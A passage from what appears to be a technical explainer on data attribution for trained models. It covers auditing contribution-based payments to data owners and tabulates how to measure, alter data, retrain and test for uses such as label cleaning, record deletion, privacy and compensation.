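If the parties agree to pay by contribution, they can retrain smaller models with and without each catalogue, replacing the removed catalogue with the data the developers would otherwise have bought, and repeat this over several seeds. The developers hold the data and the training code, so an owner would have to rely on an independent auditor. Payments based on Shapley shares need extra checks, because owners may be able to raise their shares by submitting copies or splitting their data between accounts, and a different performance measure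 can change who gets the most.

### Matching the question to the use

| Use | Behaviour to measure | Change to the data | Training process | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong labels | Margin or logit on a small verified set | Delete or correct one example | A small adjustment of the existing model is usually enough | Inspect the top of the ranking, or delete it, retrain and compare with random deletion |
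| Tracing a wrong answer | Probability of the wrong claim | Correct the documents that both influenced and support it | Retraining, or further fine-tuning if the aim is to repair the current model | Ask the question again in new words |
| Removing a dangerous habit | Rate of the habit over many prompts | Delete the whole group of examples that teach it | Retraining with several seeds | New prompts, a control that loses random data, and a check on ordinary abilities |
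| Deleting a person's records | Everything the model does | Delete the records named in the request | Retraining from scratch, or a correction with a proven limit on its error | Comparison with models that never had the records |
| Keeping a fact private | Probability of revealing it, however users ask | Delete every copy, or leave the data alone and suppress the output | Retraining, or extra training and filters | Attempts to extract the fact |
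| Paying for improvement | An agreed performance score | Delete a whole catalogue and replace it with the likely alternative | Retraining with several seeds | Repeated runs with and without the catalogue |
| Dividing a fixed sum | An agreed performance score | Add the catalogue to every combination of the others | A model for each combination, usually estimated from a sample | Shares add up to the total and change little if owners copy or split their data |
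| Paying for a particular output | Resemblance to the work, or ability to recite it | Delete the work and its copies | The original training run repeated without them | Whether the repeated run still produces the resemblance |
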